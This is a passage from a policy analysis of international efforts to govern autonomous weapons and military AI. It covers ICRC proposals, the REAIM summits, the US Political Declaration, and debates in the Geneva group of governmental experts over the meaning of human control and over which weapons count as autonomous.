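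A munition that hunts radars, such as the Harpy, is harder to assess. A military radar is a permitted target, but the munition may circle for some time before one switches on, and the commander does not know exactly where that will be. An enemy may have parked a mobile radar beside a clinic. The commander would have to choose an area without civilians, limit the search time and the number of munitions launched, and, if no operator could recall a munition, make sure it would disable itself if it found no target. These conditions might allow its use over an evacuated front line but not over a city.

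The commander would also have to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. The ICRC accepts that destroying one radar may be worth more as part of a larger attack on an enemy's air defences. But that attack must have defined limits, so the commander could not justify each strike by pointing to the whole war.

The ban proposed by the ICRC would make a drone that attacks people who match a profile illegal everywhere, even if it operated in a desert where everyone was a soldier, or if an operator was watching and could stop it. The ban would not apply if the operator selected a particular person and the drone followed that target, because the ICRC does not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon.

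Soldiers inside a tank would have less protection than soldiers on foot, since the target profile would represent the tank. This distinction is awkward for the argument from dignity, because the crew would die without anyone having chosen them. It makes more sense as a legal rule, because a tank's status as a lawful target is more stable than that of a person, who may be wounded or surrendering. The ban on targeting people and the limit to military objectives by nature also support each other. A designer might try to avoid the ban by programming a drone to target motorcycles, but the limit would rule this out because an ordinary motorcycle is not a military objective by nature.

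### Disagreements among supporters

In their joint appeals, Guterres and Spoljaric ask for prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons, although Guterres's statement that lethal autonomous weapons have no place in the world sounds like a call for a complete ban. Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban some systems and regulate others, so these positions differ less in practice than their slogans do.

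Supporters differ more over what a first treaty must contain. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots consider a ban on targeting people essential, but the coalition's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) acknowledges that governments have not addressed the issue in the GGE's draft. At the September meeting, Brazil emphasised predictability and the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects, while Mexico wanted better traceability, meaning records that let investigators reconstruct why a weapon attacked. Austria worried about "a myriad of national approaches" to the law, according to the United Nations transcript.

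Pakistan submitted a paper on the elements of a legal instrument in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. It supports such an instrument, while India, its neighbour and rival, is wary of early negotiations. One plausible explanation is that Pakistan, as the poorer of the two, has more to gain from a limit on both.

Another disagreement is whether to regulate only weapons or decision-support systems as well. The ICRC's position paper covers only weapons, although the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists decision-support systems among the military uses of AI that concern it. Maat for Peace, a human rights organisation, told the September meeting that governments should ban the most dangerous systems and regulate other military AI too. *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025), from the research institute SIPRI, warns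 that governments may be missing a chance to align talks on autonomous weapons with wider talks on military AI.

A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would be easier to define and would affect fewer military programmes than a broader one. But it would not cover operators who approve a computer's list of targets in seconds, and they may exercise no more judgment than operators who activate an autonomous weapon. It might even encourage armies to add a hurried approval step so that their weapons fell outside the rules.

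Supporters also disagree about where to negotiate. South Africa fears that moving the talks out of the CCW would deepen divisions. Stop Killer Robots thinks starting negotiations matters more than the choice of forum, and points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of parties can trigger a negotiating conference open to all states. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) argues for a separate process in which no single state could block a treaty.

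### A treaty without the leading producers

The main objection to such a process is that the states with the most advanced weapons might stay away. In September, Singapore called a binding instrument the "gold standard" but said that a premature one without the most capable states would hardly be effective. Such a treaty might bind only governments that had no plans to build these weapons, while Russia and the United States carried on.

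Stop Killer Robots replies that willing states should go ahead with a treaty anyway, because it would protect norms that others are eroding. Norms can also affect countries outside a treaty. If members refuse to buy a weapon, manufacturers lose customers. Allies may have to leave it out of joint operations with members, and officers in non-member states may hesitate to order attacks that much of the world considers illegitimate.

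The landmine treaty offers some support for this reply. The ICRC reports a vast fall in mine victims since the treaty was adopted, even though several military powers never joined. But Al-Monitor notes that some European countries have recently left the treaty because of Russian threats. Governments may be more likely to abandon a norm when the country ignoring it is a neighbour rather than a distant power.

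The objection also assumes that states without these weapons will not acquire them. Many could buy cheap autonomous drones within a few years, and a treaty would commit them before they did. The treaty could therefore slow the spread even if the leading producers stayed out, though it could not protect its members from attack by a country that refused to join.

Keeping those producers in the talks also has a drawback. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the September text, which lost its references to predictability and reliability. Supporters may have to choose between a strict treaty that the main producers reject and a looser one they might sign. The strict treaty looks more useful for banning weapons that target people, because a text that leaves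 those weapons legal would give the producers no reason to stop building them.

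## States that want both faster adoption and common rules

Many governments want both to field military AI and to agree on rules for it. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany are all building or buying it. They also want safeguards that apply through a system's whole life cycle, from design and testing to use and retirement, and they have mostly started with non-binding ones. All six are allies of the United States, so the American push for faster adoption affects them directly.

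### What the six governments want

All six had submitted their views to the United Nations by April 2025. South Korea, the bluntest about timing, called legally binding rules "premature" while governments lack a shared understanding of what responsible military AI means. It also warned that an overly restrictive debate could stifle innovation. Japan worried that treating particular AI technologies as problems might have "a chilling effect" on civilian industry. In July 2024 its defence ministry had listed seven priority uses for AI, including office work, command and control, and identifying targets, and had called human involvement essential.

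One heading in the Netherlands' *National contribution to SG report* (2025) reads "More human control does not ensure more responsible AI". The Netherlands wants people to keep "context-appropriate" judgment and control, but would decide case by case how much they need. One factor it lists is whether closer control would stop a system from working in a hostile environment, as might happen to a drone that needs an operator's approval when the enemy is jamming its radio. The Netherlands also wants international rules to leave states free to innovate within existing law.

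The United Kingdom uses similar language about human involvement, and in November 2024 its defence ministry turned its principles into internal rules by instructing its teams on how to build dependable AI. The UK is also more open to hard limits than South Korea, since it included arms control agreements among the measures governments should discuss.

France wants its forces to certify each system for a defined use and recheck it at intervals. It would also repeat a weapon's legal review whenever a new component might significantly change the weapon's effects. But it opposes "overly broad prohibitions" on research. Germany considers a "framework of human control" necessary for every weapon. This framework combines human judgment with technical and legal limits on how an algorithm may operate. Germany is equally firm in opposing anything that would hamper technological progress.

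The six differ more over autonomous weapons than over military AI in general. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 states, that they were ready to move towards negotiations on a new instrument. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists France and Germany among the 42, but not the other four. South Korea's absence fits its view that binding rules are premature. The Netherlands may have stayed out for a procedural reason, because one of its diplomats was chairing the talks.

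### REAIM's three summits

The group's main joint project is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. Companies, researchers and civil society groups take part alongside governments, and the resulting documents are non-binding.

The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. Mahmoud Javadi and Michal Onderco write in a commentary for the European Leadership Network that 2,000 people attended and that 57 states, including China, endorsed the summit's *Call to Action* on the final day. The document contained nine actions, mainly about building knowledge and sharing good practice. In April 2025 the Dutch government put the number of endorsing states at 58, including the Netherlands. More states seem to have endorsed the document after the summit, because Javadi and Onderco name Austria and Ireland as the only EU members that did not,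 whereas the EU told the UN in 2025 that all its members had.

South Korea's summit on 9 and 10 September 2024 produced a *Blueprint for Action* with more practical guidelines, according to NDTV's *South Korea Summit Announces 'Blueprint' For Using AI In The Military*. Governments that endorsed it agreed that responsible use means obeying international law, keeping people accountable, making AI reliable and easier to explain, and maintaining appropriate human involvement. They also stressed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Military Use, Nuclear Use Decisions Must Be Controlled by Humans* (2024). The Japan Times counted 60 endorsements from 96 participating countries on the closing day, and two days later South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the figure at 61 in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*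 (2024). The United States endorsed the document, but China did not, although it sent a delegation to the summit.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, five months later than planned. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action* by REAIM (2026), focuses on procedures. Endorsers invite governments to test systems for defined uses, conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, train operators before a system enters service, keep audit trails, and appoint a senior official for responsible AI. Decision-support software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Governments should also share information about their policies and consider ways to communicate in a crisis, so that an accident does not escalate.

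The document adopts the phrase "responsible by design", which means planning for responsible use from the start of a project. An expert commission launched by the Dutch had already used the phrase as the title of its September 2025 report, published after 18 months of work, according to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Responsible by Design*.

Much of the document's wording is conditional. Governments should "consider" risk assessments before they deploy a system, so a government that considered an assessment and then skipped it would arguably have met its commitment. The document also omits nuclear weapons, an important subject that the *Blueprint* covers.

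Even so, only 35 states had endorsed it when the summit closed on 5 February. Ariga counted 85 states attending, and Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 80. More governments joined later. An undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names, including all six governments discussed here. That is still about 15 fewer than in 2024, and the list includes neither the United States nor China.

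### Why support fell

The text itself is unlikely to explain governments' reluctance to sign, since it adds few demands to those they had accepted in Seoul. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the Trump administration has unsettled US alliances, and that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington, and to a lesser extent Beijing, find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. The United States and China also sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

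The American reversal followed a change of government. In July 2025 the White House complained that "too many" international efforts on AI had promoted burdensome regulation (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*). The United States faced much the same rivals in 2026 as in 2024, which is evidence that security needs alone don't determine states' positions. China, by contrast, endorsed the 2023 document and rejected the next two under the same leadership.

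Ariga adds that governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might accept limits if its rivals did but fears being the only one to do so. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they faced the same dilemma in 2024, when about 60 states signed. It may have worsened after the United States stepped back.

Five EU members are missing from the Spanish list: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All but Slovakia border Russia and rely heavily on American protection. Lithuania told the UN in 2025 that states should avoid excessive restrictions, "especially if irresponsible states refuse to accept any such constraints". These absences are consistent with fear of Russia and reluctance to annoy Washington. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine, which also border Russia, all signed.

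### The US-led Political Declaration

The United States once had its own project of this kind. On the last day of the Hague summit, it announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The announcement surprised the organisers, according to the European Leadership Network commentary. Javadi and Onderco think Washington wanted to build a coalition around its own view of military AI, with China in mind. They also suggest that the *Call to Action* omitted any mention of the declaration partly to keep China's support.

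The declaration is non-binding and consists of ten measures addressed only to states. They include legal reviews, appropriate oversight, efforts to reduce unintended bias, and explicit, well-defined uses for each system. States should also develop military AI with methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. This helps a ministry check its own work but gives other countries no right of inspection.

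By January 2024, 51 countries had joined the declaration, including every EU member. Some joint work followed, and Germany and Austria led a working group on oversight. In April 2025 Germany still described itself as actively engaged in carrying out the declaration, but by February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn described the training and support for other countries under it as work "previously done". The commitments remain on paper, but the United States no longer appears to be leading joint work to carry them out.

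### The price of compatibility with American forces

States can hold a summit without the United States more easily than they can conduct a military operation without it. Allied forces that fight together must exchange data quickly, so their software has to be compatible. Germany told the UN that AI would make it harder for NATO armies to work together and that common standards therefore mattered.

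Ariga argues that compatibility with American systems makes allies dependent on the United States, because allies that build on American platforms also take on American update cycles, testing regimes and technical standards. The US government encourages this through an export programme, created in 2025, that promotes "full-stack" packages of cloud services, data systems, models and applications.

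Suppose a French headquarters uses American software to rank targets. If the Pentagon replaces the underlying model soon after each new release, French reviewers may have to repeat their certification every month or two. They could insist on their own tests and fall behind the version the Americans are using, or accept the American tests and let a strategy that treats some testing as a barrier influence what French officers rely on.

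Ariga compares this with the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The jet depends on software, data and logistics that the United States controls, and some European operators fear that Washington could in effect ground their jets by withholding updates. Military AI also creates the opposite danger, that updates may arrive faster than an ally can check them.

American suppliers also create uncertainty. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to remove safeguards from its models and the US government banned the models, although American forces kept using one of them, Claude, in operations against Iran. An ally that had built its procedures around Claude would have had no say in the dispute.

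France is trying to limit its dependence. Grantland and colleagues report that it set up a defence AI agency in 2024, plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030, and has an agreement with the French company Mistral AI for models and services. Few countries can afford to do the same. Domestic models would not remove that dependence, since they would still have to exchange data with American ones.

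Ariga believes the other allies have more leverage than they use. The United States needs Dutch chip-making equipment and Japanese and South Korean chip expertise, and it has set up an initiative called Pax Silica to secure these supply chains. The initiative's members could agree on common requirements for testing, audits, documentation and incident reports, and allow only suppliers that meet them to take part in joint projects. Suppliers that didn't meet the requirements would lose business, which is a stronger incentive than a declaration.

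The plan's weakness is that allies depend on Washington for much more than software. A government that counts on American troops to deter Russia or North Korea will hesitate to hold back chip equipment over a testing standard. It might more easily refuse to install a new model on its own systems until it has the test results. That would protect its own safeguards but reduce compatibility somewhat.

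### States that want training and access as well as limits

The six governments can argue about testing standards because they have engineers who can apply them, but many other governments do not. In 2025 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran five regional consultations for REAIM's hosts, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi (for Africa) and New York (for Latin America). Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that many participants lacked the money, staff and digital infrastructure to manage the risks of military AI. They also worried about imported systems that do not suit local conditions, and about their limited ability to buy such systems responsibly.

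These states need training partly because limits on military AI don't work without it. A ministry with nobody who can test a targeting program has to trust the seller, whatever rules its government has endorsed. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights made a related point to the UN, listing the sharing of technical knowledge among its principles for regulating military AI. It also wanted governance to cover the mining of cobalt, lithium and rare earths. The technology depends on these minerals, and mining them has fuelled conflict in Africa.

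Priorities varied by region. African governments focused on armed groups acquiring AI, while several in West Asia and the Middle East were most concerned about its effect on nuclear stability. Participants noted that Latin America has no wars between states, and armed forces there often have non-combat tasks such as building airports. Governments in the region welcomed AI for logistics, humanitarian support and peacekeeping, but several objected to calling greater lethality an "opportunity" in a discussion of responsible use, which they saw as a contradiction.

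Afina also found that many states would rather deliberate in UN forums than in initiatives outside the UN. The report summarises the discussions without counting how many states held each view, so it is better evidence of which concerns exist than of how widely governments share them.

In A Coruña, REAIM's members proposed regional centres of expertise, directories of contacts and technology cooperation, but committed no money to them. The Spanish list of endorsing countries includes only four from Africa (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three from Latin America (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). Most of the countries that might benefit from the training promised in the document have therefore not endorsed it.

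### Can middle powers carry REAIM forward?

Horowitz and Kahn think middle powers should continue the REAIM summits without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Countries such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain created and hosted the summits, so they do not need a great power to run them. Armies are already adopting AI, often under haphazard policies or none, and want to know how to use it safely. REAIM could help them exchange experience and could take over the training previously linked to the Political Declaration. The hosts would still invite the United States and China but should not worry about how much they take part. Horowitz and Kahn accept that this could make a broad international consensus less likely.

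Critics fear that voluntary principles make new weapons seem legitimate without restraining anyone. A government could endorse a loosely worded document, change nothing about its practices, and still describe its next weapon as responsible. Mexico told the UN that, without clear legal frameworks, the word "responsible" should not be read as tacit acceptance of autonomous, AI-enabled military capabilities. Russia objects for different reasons. It calls the summits divisive and says responsible use is a Western concept with no basis in international law. It wants the discussion to stay mainly in the GGE, where it can block decisions.

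The critics are right that these principles do not constrain a great power that changes its policy. In September 2024 the United States endorsed a document that stressed reliable AI. Sixteen months later the Pentagon listed test and evaluation requirements among the barriers a board could waive. The other endorsers could not hold the United States to its earlier commitment.

There is less evidence that the principles legitimise deployment. France's defence minister was calling AI essential to military superiority in 2019, four years before the first summit, and South Korea and Japan have dangerous neighbours, which gives them a reason to adopt military AI regardless of the summits. States also seem able to support both voluntary principles and stronger rules. Of the 45 states on the Spanish list, 22 had also joined the September 2025 call to move towards negotiations on autonomous weapons,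 although that call left open whether the result would be binding. Legitimacy may matter more to governments that are still undecided about buying such systems.

Voluntary principles are most likely to have an effect inside defence ministries. The summit document is not binding, but a ministry can write a testing requirement into a contract that binds the supplier. Afina reports that since 2024 states have developed new strategies and identified good practices in procurement and legal review. This is encouraging, but the states were describing their own progress, and some would probably have made it without REAIM.

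Horowitz and Kahn's proposal is therefore convincing for training, testing methods and the exchange of experience, where 45 willing countries are enough to do useful work. It is much less convincing as a way to limit the use of force because it would not restrain the states outside it, and a treaty without the leading producers would have the same problem.

REAIM also faces competition from the UN. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that governments and campaigners met in Geneva in June 2026 for the first exchange on military AI under UN auspices. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes these meetings as a chance to bring scattered initiatives into one forum, but warns that the great powers are reluctant. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, have also led the UN effort, so they could use the UN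 for debate among all states and REAIM for technical work.

Outsiders could judge that technical work more easily if they could see some of it. The A Coruña document encourages governments to set up ways to report incidents, but does not call on them to publish the reports. If the governments that endorsed it published even brief accounts of failed tests and accidents, other armies could learn from them, and critics could check whether the principles had changed anything.

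## What human control means and whether the law requires it

The governments that met in A Coruña could agree that software should support human judgment partly because their document did not define how much judgment was enough. The GGE in Geneva has tried to define it. Its members spent three years arguing over a few words for a possible treaty, and at the final session, which ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026, they were still arguing over the word order.

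In one example, an officer sends a drone to search 20 square kilometres of farmland for up to two hours and attack self-propelled guns, which are armoured vehicles that carry artillery. An operator watches the video and approves each strike. After 40 minutes, enemy jamming cuts the radio link. The officer has authorised the drone to continue without the link, so it finds and destroys a vehicle that matches its target profile, although no person has seen that vehicle. Whether people controlled this attack depends on which wording of human control one applies.

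### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Supporters of a treaty would ask whether the officer had meaningful human control, and so could understand, limit and answer for the strike. They do not insist that someone steer the weapon throughout. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Stop Killer Robots told the GGE on 1 September that the level of control should always be sufficient and that only the measures for reaching it should vary. (Speech-recognition software produced the UN transcripts, so individual words may be wrong.) Using the drone over an evacuated front line might meet this standard, provided the officer knew how it behaved without a link. It would probably fail if farm workers were coming and going, because what the officer knew at launch would soon be out of date.

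The Pentagon directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", focuses on the people in charge of the weapon rather than the weapon itself. The officer chose the area, the type of target and what the drone should do if jammed. If the Pentagon considers that much judgment appropriate for the mission, the officer has met the standard, even though nobody looked at the target.

The GGE's own compromise was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Sweden told the September session that it and many other states had long supported meaningful human control and had already given ground by accepting this phrase. Delegates were still debating what it meant a year earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025). In the rolling text of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS answered with a list of measures. States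 should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
- make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make by itself;
- prevent it from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
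- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The drone could satisfy most of this list. The officer limited the area, the time and the type of target, though not necessarily the number of strikes. Jamming prevented the officer from recalling the drone, but the text joined deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or", so a timer that disabled the drone after two hours would be enough.

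*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations replied that this would not protect civilians or uphold the law. Varella works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which wants a treaty, but the objection is easy to understand, because good faith and care describe how a person decides and require nothing of the machine. An officer who checked the available intelligence and honestly believed that the farmland was empty would meet this standard, whether or not the drone had a timer.

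In den Bosch, the GGE's chair, proposed new wording in August, "control and human judgment". He explained on 1 September that several delegations found "human" directly before "control" unclear and ambiguous. The adjective now applies only to judgment, whereas in the old order it could apply to both nouns. South Korea and the United States welcomed the change. The US delegate said that armed forces had built automated measures of control into weapons for decades. A torpedo with a built-in limit on its range would be an example. The British delegate had argued on the opening day that people exercise judgment while states put measures of control over their systems, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 31 August.

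Portugal feared that putting control before judgment in the wording would allow control without a human in the loop. Egypt objected that judgment comes first, because a person must decide what the law allows before any control can put that decision into effect. It argued that under the new order, a weapon might count as compliant because of its technical mechanisms alone, and human judgment would become "an afterthought". Peru said it could not accept any wording under which the system itself might exercise control.

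To balance the change, in den Bosch added a sentence providing that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, as long as they determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the weapon's use will comply with IHL. Germany, which preferred the old order, thought the content of these paragraphs mattered more than the order of two nouns. That seems right, since the added sentence made clear that people exercise the control. But under that sentence, the drone would meet the requirement without anyone having to reconsider the attack after launch. The target profile, the boundary on the map and the timer would all count as indirect control, and the officer's decision before launch would count as the determination.

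### Tracking reasons and tracing acts

Philosophers have tried to define what counts as real human control over a system that nobody is directly operating. In the most influential account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing.

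A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour demonstrably responds to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many devices and programs lie between the people and the result. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. An officer who wants to destroy an enemy artillery vehicle without killing civilians would hold fire if a family were sheltering beside it. A drone that could recognise the family and would also hold fire would be tracking that reason. A drone that responded only to the shape of the vehicle would fail the test, even on a day when no family was there.

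The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it might have. That person must also be in a position to see that others could rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The officer meets this condition if someone has explained how the drone behaves under jamming. But if a programmer made "continue the attack" the default, the manual never mentioned it, and the officer assumed that the drone would fly home, then each of them understands only part of what happened, and the strike may not trace back to anyone.

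This account explains why an operator's presence is weak evidence of human control. An operator who approves targets without understanding them may have less control, in this sense, than an engineer who set careful limits a month earlier. The account therefore supports the American and British view that control can be indirect. But it also supports the worry that preset limits are not enough, because a map boundary and a timer do not make the drone respond to the family.

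The account is harder to use as a rule. Tracking is a matter of degree, since no drone responds to every reason a decent officer would consider. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no threshold that a military lawyer could apply. It is also unclear whose reasons count when an officer, a government and the law disagree. A drone that carried out a commander's plan to kill villagers would be under the commander's control in the everyday sense. The two philosophers avoid calling this meaningful control by requiring the system to respond to moral reasons, but this makes the concept depend on ethics, which several governments want to keep out of a text about the law of war.

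### Is control a legal duty or a means of obeying the law?

On 1 September, Turkey argued against treating human control as a legal requirement. A rule of customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, requires consistent practice by states and a belief among them that the law obliges them to act that way. Turkey said that practice with autonomous weapons is still forming, so no separate rule on human control can exist yet. It added that it fully agreed with human control as a matter of policy.

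The United States supported Turkey on this point. Its delegate described control and human judgment as "components of IHL compliance" that are not, and should not be, legal rules or standards. The law on attacks requires people to make certain judgments in good faith, based on the information available at the time, as the GGE agreed in 2019. The United States was willing to list measures that help people do this, but would not accept a standard of control that makes a set of measures compulsory. It also objected to in den Bosch's added sentence, because it did not think that existing law requires a specific finding that each use will be lawful, or that such a finding is always possible in practice.

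Russia, by contrast, accepted that people must exercise control and judgment over autonomous weapons, but wanted each state to choose the methods. It proposed deleting the part of the sentence about anticipated effects, arguing that forecasts can be wrong or open to different interpretations. Its delegate asked who would later decide whether a commander had forecast the effects correctly. The remaining sentence would have required human beings to exercise control "directly or indirectly in accordance with applicable IHL". Russia was therefore more comfortable than the United States with the words "human control", but accepting them commits a state to very little if every state may decide what they require.

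The European Union wanted the text to secure human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life cycle, with measures to ensure that states retain them. Pakistan listed human judgment and control among the parts of the framework that the final report had to preserve. In March, it had responded to the complaint that these terms do not appear in IHL by arguing, as Varella reports, that states should ask whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century rather than whether the terms are old.

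Turkey and the United States have the stronger argument on custom. The states that want a treaty are asking for a new rule, which suggests that many of them doubt a sufficient one exists. But the law might require control on other grounds. France argued from the existing duties of a commander, who must reasonably anticipate a weapon's effects, direct them at a specific military objective and limit incidental harm to civilians. A commander cannot do these things with a weapon that nobody controls, so France concluded that people must control the autonomous systems they deploy. On this view, the duty follows from rules that every party to the convention already accepts.

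The United States came close to conceding this when its delegate said that people need to give effect to their judgments through control, directly or indirectly. The remaining disagreement is over whether a lack of control is itself a violation. Suppose the officer launches the drone with no timer and no limit on the area, and by luck it destroys the right vehicle without harming anyone else. If control is a separate legal standard, the officer broke the law at launch. If control is only a means of complying with IHL, a prosecutor would have to show that the officer broke another rule, perhaps by failing to take feasible precautions. That is harder to prove, and the answer might depend on what a reasonable officer would have known at the time.

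Egypt had offered a way to reconcile the two views in March. It proposed that, to "ensure compliance with IHL", human judgment and control throughout the life cycle "is required". Control would then be compulsory as a means of applying existing law, not as an independent rule. Czechia did not want a new standard, but it still insisted that people must make the legal assessment, even if software recognises and classifies objects.

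Whether the law requires human control also matters outside Geneva. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models to the Pentagon. Varella quotes the contract's alleged wording, which bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law requires human control, this restriction depends on regulations and on a policy that the department can rewrite.

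### Optional measures and Ireland's compromise

Delegates also argued about whether the measures on the list were compulsory, since even a government that rejects a general standard might accept specific duties. India, South Korea, Czechia and Turkey considered the measures examples. India pointed out that some of these weapons cannot be deactivated in time because of their design. France thought that not every measure was necessary in every case. Ireland wanted the measures to remain mandatory and warned that the text would do little more than restate IHL if they became illustrative.

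The hardest measure to agree on was a limit on how many attacks a weapon can make by itself. In den Bosch removed it, saying that the limit on the scale of an operation might already cover the point. Czechia supported the removal because a defensive system may have to fire many times in a short period against incoming threats. Italy claimed that a limit per weapon could lead armies to deploy more weapons. Egypt regretted losing one of the few safeguards that others could count and verify. Stop Killer Robots could not see how a weapon able to make unlimited attacks could be lawful or acceptable.

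Czechia's example is a good reason not to impose the same limit on every weapon, but it does not apply to the drone over the farmland. A ship's gun that fires 50 times in a minute does so in much the same situation each time, whereas the officer using a drone to attack vehicles in five villages has to foresee five different situations. A rule could require a limit for weapons that search for targets but not for those that defend a fixed position. The delegates mostly debated whether to keep the limit for all weapons or drop it entirely.

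Ireland then proposed the most promising compromise of the session. It accepted "control and human judgment" and agreed that this did not mean constant direct control. In return, people would have to retain the judgment needed to determine that a weapon's effects will comply with IHL, and "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Ireland did not want a single decision before activation to replace human judgment indefinitely, because, its delegate argued, that decision means less the longer the weapon operates.

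Brazil and Mexico backed the proposal, Austria and New Zealand thought it might bridge differing positions, and France found several of its ideas promising. South Korea wanted more time to study it. Germany liked it but suggested deleting the words "throughout the operation of the system", because readers might take them to require constant oversight after all.

Those six words might determine whether the drone complies. Under Ireland's version, the officer must still be able to act on a change of judgment 80 minutes after launch, when the jamming has lasted 40 minutes and a column of refugees has entered the area. A drone with no link cannot receive that decision, so it could comply only if built-in instructions to abort, such as "return if people are near the target", count as the officer's retained capacity. Under Germany's version, an army could argue that setting those limits before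 launch was enough. Austria insisted that it could not accept a one-off authorisation and asked for the text to explicitly mention changing circumstances.

Turkey had the opposite concern. It wanted weapons to keep enough autonomy to complete their missions or defend themselves when an enemy jams their links. This is a serious military point, since a drone that always turns back when jammed gives the enemy an easy defence. But the argument covers very different missions. Finishing an attack on a gun the operator has already marked requires little new judgment, while continuing to look for other guns requires a great deal.

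### Which weapons count

These duties would apply to the drone only if it met the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The GGE calls the definition in paragraph 25 of its report a "characterization" because it is only a working description. As Pakistan stressed, the paragraph does not itself prohibit or permit anything. It determines which weapons a future instrument could cover.

In December, the rolling text described weapons and other components that together can find, choose and attack a target without an operator taking part in those steps. The basic idea changed little after that. The components need not be in one machine, and Russia wanted to be sure the description would also cover a system whose sensors, command unit and weapon were in different places.

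The argument was mostly about the two sentences that followed. Under one, a weapon still counts if a person has merely designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets. Under the other, it does not count if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. This excludes guided missiles that home in on something a person has chosen.

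The word "group" could have made the exclusion very broad. If "enemy tanks" is a group, an officer who orders a drone to attack enemy tanks has determined the group, and the drone no longer counts as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC warned of this on 31 August, using the example of "tanks in general". Pakistan explained that armies usually define groups by their characteristics, so the second sentence might undo the first. The paragraph would then leave out the weapons that worried governments most, those an army releases over a wide area to find their own targets.

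Norway offered a practical way to tell the cases apart. A weapon falls outside the definition if the operator has chosen either one individual target, such as an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate, or one individual group whose members are together in space and time. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is such a group, even if nobody has singled out each tank. Vehicles do not form such a group merely because they belong to the enemy. Norway said that a weapon does fall within the definition if the operator names three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield, because they are neither one target nor one group. Yet a person has thought more about each of those fighters than about each tank in the convoy, so the distinction reflects place and time more than human judgment.

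Hours before the GGE adopted its report, in den Bosch read the shared understanding into the record. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, a specific group is one that the people behind the attack have themselves determined, for example a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category or class of targets, and the weapon determines which objects within it to attack, the exclusion does not apply. This largely answers the ICRC and Pakistan. It also means that the drone counts, because it had only a type of vehicle to look for. If the operator had marked one particular gun before the jamming began, and the drone had only finished that attack, it would not have counted.

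The time between choosing a target and attacking it posed a further difficulty. Brazil accepted that the exclusion should cover ordinary "fire and forget" missiles, which reach their targets quickly. But a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it attacks, might search for a chosen target for hours or days. An operator could select a military truck at dawn, and the truck could be beside a school when the munition found it at noon. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack.

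Other delegations found this hard to put into words. Britain preferred to mention only the circumstances, and the United States only the timing. Israel opposed a reference to the moment of engagement, arguing that a person who has chosen the target has already made the critical judgment. Singapore observed that nobody can determine the exact circumstances of a future attack, since the weather and the enemy may change them. It suggested that operators take the "anticipated circumstances" into account. Brazil replied that this would still exclude weapons whose operators knew almost nothing about the eventual attack. China noted that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. It feared that a strict time condition would classify many old weapons as autonomous. In den Bosch did not mention timing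 in the understanding he recorded on 4 September.

### China's narrower definition

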